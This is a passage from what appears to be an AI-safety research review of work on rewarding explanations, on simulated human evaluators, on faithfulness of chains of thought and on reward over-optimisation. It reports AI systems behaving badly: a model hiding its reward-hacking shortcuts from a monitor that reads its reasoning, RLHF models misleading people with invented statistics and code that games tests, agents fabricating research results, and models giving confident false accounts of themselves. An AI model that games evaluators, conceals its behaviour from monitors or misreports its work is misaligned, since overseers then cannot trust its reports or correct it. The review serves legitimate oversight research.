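At each token of the explanation, D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the student's predictions differ from the teacher's. The teacher has seen the solution, while the student has only the problem and the explanation so far. If the teacher gives the next token a probability close to 1 and the student gives it 1/2, D is about 0.7. If the student gives it 1/1000, D is about 6.9. The teacher is therefore penalized heavily for stating an answer that the explanation hasn't led up to. If the explanation first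 points out that x⁴ and 4x² are never negative and are both zero when x is zero, the student can predict the 4. The maximum of D prevents the teacher from diluting one large leap by padding the explanation with easy tokens.

Cetin and colleagues took a small model with 7 billion weights and trained it on fewer than 17,000 mathematics and coding problems. They then trained student models on its explanations and compared them with students trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a model almost a hundred times larger. Other models had tidied up R1's reasoning beforehand, but the small model's explanations were unedited. The scores are averages over two mathematics tests and one test of graduate-level science.

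| Student | Before training | After R1's reasoning | After the teacher's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 39.2% | 46.6% | 49.5% |
| 32 billion weights | 53.2% | 71.5% | 73.2% |

The teacher's lead over R1 is modest. On one of the mathematics tests, which has 30 problems, it amounts to one extra problem for each student. The lead was wider when students saw only 1,000 examples (47.4% against 42.4% for the smaller student). Even matching R1 is impressive for such a small teacher, as is improving a student more than four times its size. The teacher also wrote useful explanations for a number puzzle it had never trained on.

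To check the reward, Cetin and colleagues had the teacher write 16 explanations of each problem, ranked them by reward and trained a separate student on each rank. The ranking closely predicted how well the students did, with a correlation above 0.89. This bears on Byrnes's worry about judges with fixed weights, because the student that supplies the reward has fixed weights, and the reward still predicted which explanations would teach a student whose weights change. However, the teacher wrote the 16 explanations before reinforcement learning, so the correlation doesn't show how well the reward predicts learning once the teacher is trained to raise it. Cetin and colleagues report that a poor balance between the reward's two terms produced repetitive and overlong explanations.

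In the March proposal, K would discourage an AI from announcing that a resonance exists and asking the simulated human to agree. But a new concept is surprising when it first appears, however carefully the AI leads up to it. With a large λ, the AI would probably do better by avoiding the concept, even when it is sound and the plan needs it.

The teacher also never has to find a solution or check whether one is correct, because it receives a correct one. If it received a wrong solution, S would reward it for making that solution seem inevitable.

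### Teaching without telling

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, addressed answer-copying differently. They trained tutors to discuss a mathematics problem with a student model. In an earlier method, the student then retried the same problem with access to the whole conversation, so the tutor got the highest reward by giving away the answer. Developers had to subtract a penalty for this and tune its size.

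Macina and colleagues changed the test. After the conversation, the student attempts a variant with different numbers or a different story but the same structure. It can see what it wrote itself, but every message from the tutor now reads "(hidden)". The tutor can therefore raise the score only by getting the student to write down reasoning that it can use again. The reward is based on

gain = (after − before) / (1 − before)

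where "before" and "after" are the student's success rates on the variant. A student that improves from 40% to 70% gives a gain of 0.5, half of the improvement that was possible. If the student gets worse, the reward is simply the drop.

This test did not produce teaching on its own. Tutors trained on the gain alone still handed over the solution in 61% of conversations, with the same gain for the student. Handing over the solution no longer raised the reward, but it didn't lower it either, so training did not remove the behavior. Macina and colleagues therefore added two conditions that a separate model judges. Everything the tutor states must be correct, and the tutor must not hand over the solution or leave only a trivial step. A conversation that fails either condition receives a fixed penalty, regardless of what the student learned.

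Their comparison of versions with and without each part suggests that the two conditions control whether the tutor tells the student the answer, while the hidden-message test affects how it teaches and how well its skills transfer to other settings. On a collection of real tutoring conversations, an independent scoring model rated the smallest tutor's replies higher than the human teachers' 78% of the time after training, up from 30%. The experiments included no human learners, so this is evidence about how another model rates teaching.

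The hidden-message test would fit the March proposal well. After reading about the resonance, the simulated human could write its own notes, lose access to the AI's text and predict the result of a changed experiment from the notes alone. This would make it much harder for the AI to pass on a disguised number, though the AI could still get the simulated human to copy the disguised number into its notes. The condition that everything the tutor states must be correct is harder to apply here, because a model can check school mathematics, but the overseer is still trying to find out whether a new physical concept is correct.

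Training also removed one good teaching habit. Human tutors gradually withdraw their help and set independent work, which helps students with later problems. The trained tutors stopped doing this because each training conversation covered a single problem. An AI that has to teach a concept in forty lessons would have the same problem if it were rewarded lesson by lesson, because the early lessons matter mainly for the later ones. Rewarding it for the whole course would solve that, but would also give it the long planning horizon that MONA is designed to avoid.

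### Whether better solvers are easier to follow

None of this special training would be necessary if models that reason well also wrote reasoning that weaker models could use. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested this with 84,396 pieces of written reasoning from 12 models. They cut each one off at various points, gave the first part to a weak model and let it finish the problem. If μ(x) is the share of problems that the weak models get right after reading the first x% of the reasoning, then

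transfer utility = average of μ(x) over x = 2, 4, …, 100

A high score means that the weak models benefit early and keep benefiting, rather than only when the last line reveals the answer. Roytburg and colleagues used competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. They included only problems that all 12 models had solved, so a strong model could not score badly just because it had attempted harder problems.

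More accurate models tended to write less useful reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate at 81%, came 11th out of 12 for transfer utility. The correlation was still −0.37 after controlling for length. The ranking also stayed similar when Roytburg and colleagues cut off the reasoning just before the correct answer first appeared, so the weak models were not simply copying the answer.

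But there are large exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for transfer utility, and DeepSeek-R1 ranked fourth for accuracy and third for transfer utility. Across the 12 models, the correlation between overall ranks on the two measures is about −0.17, which is too weak to support a general rule with so few models. The results do show that more accurate models are not automatically more useful to weaker readers, and that a model can be both accurate and useful to them.

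Shorter reasoning didn't reliably help either. Gemma-3-12B wrote the shortest, averaging 686 tokens, and ranked seventh, while OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716 and ranked second. A strong model can leave out steps that it doesn't need but a weaker model does.

Roytburg and colleagues also asked whether weak models can check the reasoning they are able to continue. They found some evidence that the models can in mathematics and logic, where the steps themselves can be verified, but less evidence for reasoning that depends on facts. A weak reader may follow an argument about a resonance perfectly and still be unable to tell whether its factual claims are true.

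### Predicting what the model will do

An explanation can lead a student to the right answer even if it has nothing to do with how the AI found that answer. Researchers who want the explanation to describe the AI's own reasoning therefore measure counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets an observer predict what the AI would do on a changed input.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turned this into a training method. In their main test, they add a cue to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", and record the model's reasoning and answer. They also run the model on the question without the cue. A second model, the simulator, reads the first version with its reasoning and answer and predicts the second answer. The score is

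F = 1 if g(x, t, y, x′) = y′, and 0 otherwise

where g is the simulator, x is the question with the cue, t is the reasoning, y is the answer, x′ is the changed question and y′ is what the model actually answers to it. This looks much like the rerun reward, except that the thing repeated is the model's behaviour.

If the simulator predicts wrongly, the model gets up to ten attempts to rewrite its reasoning so that the simulator predicts correctly. Hase and Potts then train the model towards reasoning that passes and away from reasoning that fails, for up to six rounds. Adding the rewriting step made training about five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone. They want the model to state in its reasoning that a professor's opinion made the difference when it did, and only then. They are not trying to stop the model from trusting professors.

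Ordinary accuracy is misleading here. If cues change 35% of a model's answers, a monitor that never reports any influence is right 65% of the time and useless. Hase and Potts use the geometric mean

G = √(share of influenced answers caught × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

which gives that monitor a zero. A monitor that catches 80% of influenced answers and clears 90% of the others scores 85%.

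By this measure, training improved monitoring by about 35 points. Hase and Potts also tried general changes to questions, such as asking about a gas mixture instead of a mineral mixture or replacing "most" with "least". On these, the simulator's accuracy rose by only 2 points. The gain on persuading cues also did not carry over to dissuading cues, which give evidence against an answer.

The test with cues is much easier to satisfy than the test with changed questions. Every question had two possible answers, so one sentence admitting that the cue changed the answer is enough for the simulator to know that the model would otherwise have chosen the other option. For a changed question about gases, the reasoning has to convey how the model thinks about the subject, and no standard sentence does that. The failure with dissuading cues suggests that the model learned to report a particular kind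 of influence rather than influences in general. An AI rewarded for explaining its experiments could similarly learn to satisfy whichever variations the simulated human usually tries.

Rewarding explanations that help predict a model's answers can also reward information that isn't about the model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked a simulator to predict how three models would answer a second question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of their first answer. Step-by-step reasoning raised the share of exact predictions by 18 to 24 points. Short justifications written after the answer raised it by 3 to 4 points, and fluent rewritings of the evidence that had most influenced the model raised it by about 2. But one model's reasoning also helped predict other models' answers. Llama's reasoning raised the share by 24 points for Llama itself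 and by an average of 18 for the other two. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the passage, which would help anyone answer the question.

### Explanations that help weak readers and mislead strong ones

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations instead of planting cues. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a short program that picks a random whole number using two inputs, "max" (10) and "min" (2). Gemma said the results ran from 2 to 9, although the code gives 2 to 11. After an investigating agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts, down from 26 of 30, so the original names had evidently caused the mistake.

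The agent ran 5 to 15 such experiments on each behaviour and wrote a report on the likely causes. Karvonen and colleagues then trained models to write reports like these about their own behaviour, and tested the reports on five simulators of different strengths. Each simulator had to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change the behaviour, with or without the model's explanation.

The explanations made no difference before training, but afterwards they made the weakest simulators more accurate and the strongest ones less accurate. The trained models had learned to make confident, specific claims about what would change their behaviour, many of them wrong. A weak simulator that was mostly guessing probably gained even from unreliable hints, whereas a strong one could already predict well from the conversation and did worse when it relied on the explanation.

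Karvonen and colleagues trained their models to imitate the agent's reports, so they did not test training on reward from simulators, which Hase and Potts used. Their result still casts doubt on any scheme that scores an explanation by how much it improves a weak reader's performance. In the March proposal, that reader would be a simulated human. It might do better after reading an explanation that would mislead a more capable physicist, and the reward would still rise. A developer could check for this by giving the explanations to simulators of differing ability, at least until the AI surpassed them all.

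A narrower form of training worked better. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to answer only yes or no to whether a change would alter their behaviour, the models improved on new conversations, on conversations from a different source and on planted cues. They did nearly as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that read the same conversations. A short prediction checked by experiment seems to be a better training target than a full explanation that merely fits the experiments.

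The models did not seem to rely on introspection, however. Karvonen and colleagues trained one model on data about another's behaviour, and it predicted that behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. Tools that read a model's internal activity did not improve the predictions either. The natural language autoencoder, which puts that activity into words, often produced descriptions that mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that had a real effect. In these tests, running experiments on a model revealed more about it than asking it or reading its internal activity.

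### Changing the behaviour to fit the explanation

When a model's explanation doesn't match its behaviour, training can fix this by changing either one. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can do both. It asks a model to describe how it handles some kind of request, separately gives it a request of that kind, and rewards it if the description matches the response. The model never sees its description when it responds, or its response when it writes the description.

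Pres and colleagues first tested it on 100 imaginary coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. A model learned to produce realistic sequences of flips for every coin, but was told the chance of heads for only half of them. The researchers then rewarded it for stating chances that fitted its own flips, using 40 of the remaining coins and keeping 10 aside. On those 10, the match between the chances it stated and its actual flips (R², where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model that had learned the true chances of all the other coins directly reached 0.62. The reward training therefore made the model better at describing what it could already do, even for coins left out of that training.

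In the other test, the model described when it would refuse potentially harmful requests. After it was trained to make these descriptions match its behaviour, another model that read them could predict its refusals with 92% accuracy, up from 36%. Pres and colleagues also did the reverse, training the model's behaviour to match fixed descriptions. Its failure rate on a test of harmful requests fell from 15% to 0.5%, without a large increase in refusals of harmless ones.

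Making the behaviour fit the rule is clearly desirable when the rule is a promise to refuse dangerous requests, but less clearly so in science. An AI rewarded when its experiments match its explanations can either write better explanations or propose experiments that are easier to explain. Pres and colleagues note that a rule such as refusing every request that contains the word "bomb" would make a model very predictable but not very useful. In research, the pressure to be predictable could keep an AI to familiar ideas. That would reduce the risk from incomprehensible concepts, but only by imposing the alignment tax that the March proposal hopes to reduce.

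Predictability is also weak evidence that the AI is right. A child who always forgets to carry the one is easy to predict and gets many sums wrong. An AI that sincerely believes in a resonance that doesn't exist could be just as easy to predict.

### Replicating published research

Scientific papers are supposed to explain work well enough that other people can repeat it. A growing number of tests measure whether AI agents can do this, and they differ in what the agent receives and what counts as success.

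In PaperBench, an early example, an agent receives a machine-learning paper and must rebuild the work from scratch. According to *Into the Unknown* (2026), the graders use a detailed marking scheme that they developed with the paper's authors, so an agent can earn partial credit. *RECLAIM* (2026) gives the agent a paper along with any code and data its authors released. It scores the agent on evidence that the experiments ran and on how its result compares with the paper's claim. Agents succeeded much less often when no code was available, which suggests that the papers alone left out much of what an agent needs. In *NatureBench* (2026), the agent can use any method to solve the same scientific problem as the paper, but it must match or beat the published result. An agent could do that without understanding the paper's explanation.

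*PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, October 2026) extended replication beyond machine learning and set 93 tasks from 12 areas of research. Agents had to turn published claims into working procedures and evidence that others could verify. Of ten leading combinations of model and tools, the best earned 59% of the available partial credit but fully reproduced only 13 tasks (14%). There were 71 tasks that no combination fully reproduced. Agents often built plausible models and ran the right kind of simulation, but they were weakest at validation, where they had to show that the result held up.

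The gap between 59% and 14% matters because the rerun reward, as reconstructed earlier, is given only for a matching result. Suppose a simulated human could successfully rerun a sound experiment 14% of the time, and an empty concept passed 1% of the time. On the earlier assumption that one in ten strange concepts is sound, a pass would raise the probability of soundness from 10% to 61%. A failure would lower it only to about 9%, yet rejecting every plan whose rerun failed would discard 86% of the sound ones.

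The AI would also receive no reward for most of its good explanations, because the simulated human would not be skilled enough to repeat the results. The occasional successes could still be useful for training, but they would favour experiments that are easy to repeat over those that are important. Partial credit would give a steadier signal, but it requires a marking scheme, and writing the one for PaperBench took the help of people who already understood the work. For a new discovery, the AI might be the only one that understands the work well enough to write the scheme.

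Agents may also report results that they never obtained. *Into the Unknown* cites an earlier study in which coding agents chose and carried out their own research projects, and roughly 80% of the tasks contained fabricated or invalidated results. An agent replicating a paper can cheat even more easily, because the paper gives the expected result. A simulated human that reads "the dip comes at 44°" can report 44° without turning the prism. *RECLAIM*'s requirement for evidence of the run helps prevent this. One could also delete the result from the explanation before the rerun, much as Macina and colleagues hid the tutor's messages before the test.

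These tests use papers that scientists wrote for other scientists, in terms that the agents had mostly seen in training. They don't show whether an agent could replicate work based on a concept that nobody had heard of, or whether training the writer would help. To test the effect of training, one could have a model rewrite the papers that agents fail to reproduce and reward it each time an agent then gets the original results.

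### Training on what the model writes

A small training run at Google shows what can happen when training acts on the text itself instead of on what someone can do with it. The run put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning and was not part of any released model. Google tracked reward hacks, which are ways of earning a high score without doing the task properly. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

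A model under such pressure can take fewer shortcuts or stop writing about them. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, while features of its solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more frequent. The share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features track the true number of shortcuts, the model took about 126 shortcuts at the end of training for every 100 at the start. The number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, and the number it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. On these figures, the model mostly changed the words it used. Someone monitoring the run by searching for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

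Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that it stopped mentioning them in the first run because the grader could see its reasoning. One small run can't show how large the effect would be in other models, but the same incentive applies to them.

The approval reward has the same weakness. If the simulated human gives lower scores to explanations that mention doubts, failed trials or an unfamiliar concept, the AI can earn more reward by leaving these out, without changing its plan. Hase and Potts also trained a model's written reasoning, but they compared it with what the model did when they removed the cue. A model that didn't mention a cue that had changed its answer would usually lose reward, because the simulator would predict its behavior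 wrongly. This check only covers influences that somebody thinks to test.

A developer could have the AI write its explanation separately from its reasoning, reward only the explanation and let a monitor compare the two. But the same weights produce both, so an AI that learns to omit awkward facts from its explanations may start to omit them from its reasoning too.

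## How well simulated evaluators stand in for real people

In most experiments that reward explanations, the reader is a language model. Whether the results would hold for people depends on how far we can trust a learned model of human judgment, which is the first of Demski's two problems.

### The same task for people and models

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave people and language models the same task. Each saw a yes-or-no question, a "robot's" answer and a follow-up question. They predicted how the robot would answer the follow-up, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it. For the human participants, the robot was always GPT-4.

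The explanations raised the 28 participants' confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Some people abandoned a correct guess because of a plausible detail that was irrelevant to the robot's next answer. The language models seemed to learn far more from the explanations, which raised accuracy by about 15 points for the stronger of two judges and about 31 points for the weaker one.

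This comparison is rough because the people answered only a sample of the questions and the judges could decline to guess, so part of the judges' gain may come from guessing more often. But even on the questions people answered, the judge's predictions agreed with theirs only 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them, when coin tosses would agree about half the time. A developer who used such judges to measure the question reward could therefore credit an AI for explanations that would teach a real reader little.

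Zhou, Sun and colleagues ran a much larger comparison of behaviour and ratings in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026). They had 451 people and 31 language models play customers of the same AI service agent on the same 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. The simulated customers volunteered all the details at once and seldom complained. About 49% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's.

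GPT-5.1 also rated finished conversations more generously than the people who had taken part in them. On scales with three to five options, its scores were 1.11 points higher for how human the agent seemed and 0.83 points higher for how willing a customer would be to use it again. But it scored the agent slightly lower than people did on completing the task, so subtracting a fixed amount from all its scores would not correct them. A simulated human that rates this generously and rarely objects might let a confusing explanation pass.

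Zhou and colleagues combined their measures into an index from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best model scored 76.0. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or behave like humans scored at most 67.2.

In a small test, prompting GPT-5-mini with a description of the differences made some of its habits more human, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain to see whether the conclusions hold.

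Adjusting a judge to match experts is also slow. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes six rounds of adjustments to a model that graded code, using 54 collections of code that experts had already graded. Agreement with the experts plateaued despite clearer definitions, caps on scores and extra checking steps. Making the model write its reasons before its score then raised exact agreement by about nine points, to 52%. A judge tuned on only ten cases matched human judgment better on those cases than in general.

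### Making a simulated person ignorant

A simulated human may also know more than the person it represents. If it already understands plasmons, it can follow an explanation that would confuse that person, and the AI earns a reward even though the simulated human learned nothing.

In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), Balog and Bakken compared six language models with 2,359 Norwegian primary-school pupils on reading tests. The pupils gave more than 71,000 answers and got 68.7% right on average. The models scored between 95.6% and 98.5%, even though they were told to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old would and that the pupil "may not always answer correctly". Random guessing averaged 37.8%, but its spread of scores was closer to the pupils' than any model's was.

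Since the pupils and the models read the same texts, much of the models' advantage probably came from reading better. They would keep that advantage when reading about a discovery that was not in any model's training data. A simulated human might keep track of fifty new definitions on one page, where a physicist would be lost after ten, and so approve explanations that no real person could use.

Balog and Bakken therefore limited what the models could remember. In one version, a model read the text, wrote down at most four facts, and then answered without access to the text. This narrowed the gap between the models' average accuracy and the pupils' from 27 to 30 points to between 3 and 13. A control that kept facts at random did about as well, so the limit itself mattered more than the model's choice of facts.

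But the models still found different questions hard than the pupils did. Question difficulty correlated at 0.895 between two halves of the real pupils, but only at 0.22 to 0.38 between the pupils and the models limited to four facts. Random guessing reached 0.41, perhaps because questions with more options are harder for both guessers and pupils. In another version, where the models saw the question first and kept two facts, the correlation rose to 0.455 at best, but the models scored far too high. An overseer needs to know which step of an explanation would confuse a person, and a simulator can match people's average score without showing that.

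Keeping a simulated person ignorant is harder when it is being taught. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied simulated pupils that teachers use for practice. Each pupil has a written profile of what it knows and which misconceptions it must keep. For example, a pupil might subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column and get 35 for 52 − 27.

The study covered 130 conversations in which the simulated pupil had broken its profile at least once, so its figures don't show how often this happens overall. The pupils mostly erred by being too competent. In a lesson on subtraction, 66.9% of the violations involved knowledge or methods the pupil was not supposed to have.

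Xu and colleagues then recreated the moments when simulated pupils had been more competent than their profiles allowed. In the subtraction lesson, the model that had played the original pupils broke its profile again 62% of the time when it had only the teacher's last question, and 70% to 90% of the time when it also had the earlier conversation. In a science lesson, the rate rose from 22% to between 33% and 47%. A simulated human that passes a short test of its ignorance may therefore stop acting ignorant during an AI's lesson.

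The two studies differ on whether more capable models simulate people better. In the reading tests, the most capable models were the least like children, whereas Xu and colleagues found that more capable models generally kept to their profiles better. This may be because a capable model can follow a list of specific mistakes to make but cannot work out that list when given only an age. Extra reasoning did not help, and in conversations it slightly increased violations.

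*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) proposes a remedy that uses a second model as a supervisor. The supervisor would estimate the probability that someone with a given background knows a fact or method, and let the simulator use it with that probability. If the estimates are good, simulated people could know each fact or method about as often as real people do, but the idea was still under development.

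*KnowSim* (2026) gives a simulated user an explicit record of what it knows. A novice starts out knowing 10% of the relevant items well and 10% partially, struggles with 30% and is unaware of the other half. The simulator assigns known items starting with the most basic, and keeps a list of the items the user is ready to learn because it has the prerequisites. This is a working version of the commenter's hope that people can reach a strange concept through more familiar ones. But someone must first map the items and their prerequisites, and for a new science the AI might have to do this.

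A model trained without a subject, as in Byrnes's imagined experiment with linear algebra, would be more reliably ignorant of it than a model asked to pretend. Training such a model would be expensive, and it would still read and remember far better than the person it stands in for.

### When training pushes too hard on an evaluator

Even if the simulated human agrees with real people about ordinary plans, an AI trained against it can still exploit its mistakes. With further training, the learned evaluator's score keeps rising while true quality levels off and then falls, an effect researchers call over-optimisation.

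Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of one large reward model as correct. They trained smaller evaluators to predict which of two answers the large model would score higher, used these evaluators to improve a language model's answers, and then scored the improved answers with the large model.

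They measured how far the improved model had moved from the original by the Kullback–Leibler divergence K, and set d = √K. If the small evaluator simply picks its favourite of n answers, then K = log n − (n − 1)/n, and the change in true quality is

R = d(α − βd)

With reinforcement learning, it is

R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly true quality improves at first, and β how quickly the evaluator's errors reduce that improvement. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 in the first formula, true quality peaks at d = 2, when the evaluator picks from about 150 answers. At d = 4, when it picks from about 24 million, the whole gain is gone, even though the evaluator scores the chosen answer higher than ever. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula based on results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

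Larger evaluators and more training data delayed the decline in true quality. For two language models, one five times the size of the other, true quality peaked at almost the same distance, so within that narrow range a more capable model did not exploit the evaluator more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train a model on people's preferences without a separate evaluator, so the problem also occurs in those methods.

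More human data helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit on the true gain from M comparisons between pairs of answers:

gain ≤ σ √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where σ is the spread in true quality and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. Once K passes log(1 + 2pM), pushing harder cannot raise the limit, because the comparisons contain too little information about which answers are better. If p is one half, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.7σ and a million allow 5.3σ. A thousand times as much data therefore raises the limit by only about 40%.

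The experiments treated a model with 70 billion weights as the truth and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gain rose roughly with √log M, as the theory predicts. For the smallest evaluator, log M fitted almost equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

The proof assumes that people choose which answers to compare before knowing anything about the answers' quality. Periodic checks with real people could do better than this limit, because they could focus on whatever the AI has recently learned to produce. Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work, along with tests on real human preferences.

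An agent can over-optimise for a simulated person even when that person doesn't set the reward. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained a customer-service agent in conversations with a simulated customer, and rewarded it for putting a database into the right state. One version of the customer almost always phrased things the same way, while the other varied its replies more. Training reward rose faster and higher with the predictable customer. But when a different model played the customer, the agent trained with the predictable one peaked in its success on retail tasks after 600 to 700 training steps and then declined sharply, though it showed no decline with the customer it had trained with.

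In DeepMind's loan experiment, the agent trained with a more varied simulated customer earned less reward in training but eventually did better with a new customer. The other agent had probably learned ways of asking that drew extra hints from its particular simulator. The experiment suggests that rewarding explanations a simulated person can rerun would carry the same risk. It is good evidence for using varied simulators, although another language model, not a person, played the new customer.

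Developers can also use several evaluators and lower a plan's score when the evaluators disagree or are uncertain. If five evaluators give an unfamiliar plan 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1, the average is 7.4, but a rule that takes the lowest score gives it 1. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which groups of evaluators and cautious scoring reduced over-optimisation, though one found that groups do not eliminate it. Evaluators that learned from the same people are likely to share some mistakes. Cautious scoring also penalises every unfamiliar plan, whether or not it is sound, so it makes the simulated human safer partly by increasing the alignment tax.

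The simulator can also learn during training. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) notes that simulated users tend to agree with a model's errors, and proposes training them to behave more like real users. For the March proposal, that would mean regularly showing real people the explanations that had recently earned the most reward, and retraining the simulated human wherever it had rated them too highly.

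### When real people are fooled too

If an AI fools only the simulated human, a real person who looks at the result can still reject it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this safeguard in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to score well with a learned evaluator that imitates human ratings.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. People had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests. Wen and colleagues trained the reading model using two learned evaluators. They rewarded the programming model when its program passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

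After training, people approved of the models' work more often, by 6 to 14 points, although it was hardly more correct. They also accepted far more wrong answers:

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, evaluator trained on similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, evaluator trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
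| Programming, the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The reading models learned to invent convincing statistics and to argue consistently for a wrong answer, whereas the untrained model often contradicted itself. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests people thought of. People made more mistakes on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, but not because they became careless, since they also spent slightly longer on them.

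The programming result is especially worrying because the stand-in for human judgment was good by ordinary standards. Its verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, while different people's verdicts correlated with each other at only 0.63. A developer who checked agreement before training would have found the stand-in nearly as good as a second person. But it shared most of people's weaknesses, so a model that learned to exploit it also learned to exploit people, and the same problem would arise with a very faithful simulated human.

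These models were small, and the human judges worked under time limits. Only ten students judged the programming task. More time or expertise might have reduced the effect. But nobody would have the expertise to judge an incomprehensible concept, and extra time might not provide it.

Wen and colleagues tried to catch the misleading programs by reading the model's internal activity. Their detector worked very well on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on the model in this study. Rewarding true correctness helped much more. The models became more accurate and, when they were wrong, misled people far less often. This fits the arithmetic experiments, whose training also used an answer key. In those experiments, solutions that satisfied a small verifier became easier for people to check too. In the March proposal, only an independent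 rerun could take the place of the answer key.

### Working out what the evaluator believed

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest instead using a model of the human to estimate what the person believed had happened. A mistaken rating could then still be evidence of what the person wants.

In a well-known failure, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand only hovered between the ball and the camera, but people approved because it looked like grasping. Ordinary training would therefore reward hovering. If the system has information that people believed the hand was holding the ball, it can infer that grasping is good and reward that instead.

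In their theory, a person values a course of events by its features, such as whether the robot grasps the ball. If R(ω) is the value of feature ω, then

true value = Σ λ(ω) R(ω)

rating = Σ ε(ω) R(ω)

where λ(ω) is how strongly the feature is really present and ε(ω) is how strongly the person believes it is. If grasping is worth 5 points and the hand hovers, then λ = 0 and ε = 1, so the person gives 5 points to something worth nothing. A system that knows ε can still work out that grasping is worth 5.

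One rating is rarely enough to determine the value of everything that can happen, and even many ratings may not be enough. Suppose the person always believes that the hand has either both grasped and lifted the ball or done neither. The ratings then reveal only the combined value of grasping and lifting, so if the hand can grasp the ball without lifting it, we can't work out the value of that outcome. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the ratings determine the value of everything that can happen. A model is guaranteed to be complete if every combination of features that can really occur can be produced by adding and scaling combinations that the person sometimes believes have occurred.

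Nobody could write down a person's beliefs exactly, so they also ask when an imperfect model is enough. It must be able to represent every pairing of true values and ratings that the exact model allows, a condition they call covering, which ensures that the correct pairing is among the possibilities. If the model is also complete, which ensures that only one set of true values fits the ratings, the system can recover the true values from the ratings.

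An imperfect model may therefore use much finer distinctions than the person does. It could have a hundred features for different grips, as long as weighted sums of them reproduce both the person's idea of grasping and their belief about whether it happened. But more features can leave more values undetermined, so the person may have to rate a wider range of cases. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large AI model, because other researchers have found weighted sums of these that people can interpret. This proposal is preliminary and includes no experiments.

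For the March proposal, a belief model could help when an overseer approves a resonance device believing it is harmless. The system would attribute the approval to the device's supposed harmlessness, and the AI would have no reason to make a dangerous device look safe. But to score the plan, the system also needs accurate information about whether the device is harmless. The theory assumes that the system has access to λ, the features that are actually present, even where the person cannot work them out. For an incomprehensible concept, finding λ is the job of the direct translator proposed by Christiano and colleagues, who had no method that was sure to produce such a translator.

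## Experts facing concepts and proofs that machines found

In chess and mathematics, people can often confirm that a machine is right before they understand why. A chess program shows its strength by winning games, and a computer can check a proof even if no one understands it. Experts in these fields have already faced a version of Byrnes's problem, in which they had a correct result but lacked the concepts to make sense of it.

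### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) still found many human chess concepts in its neural network. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. The journal version is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

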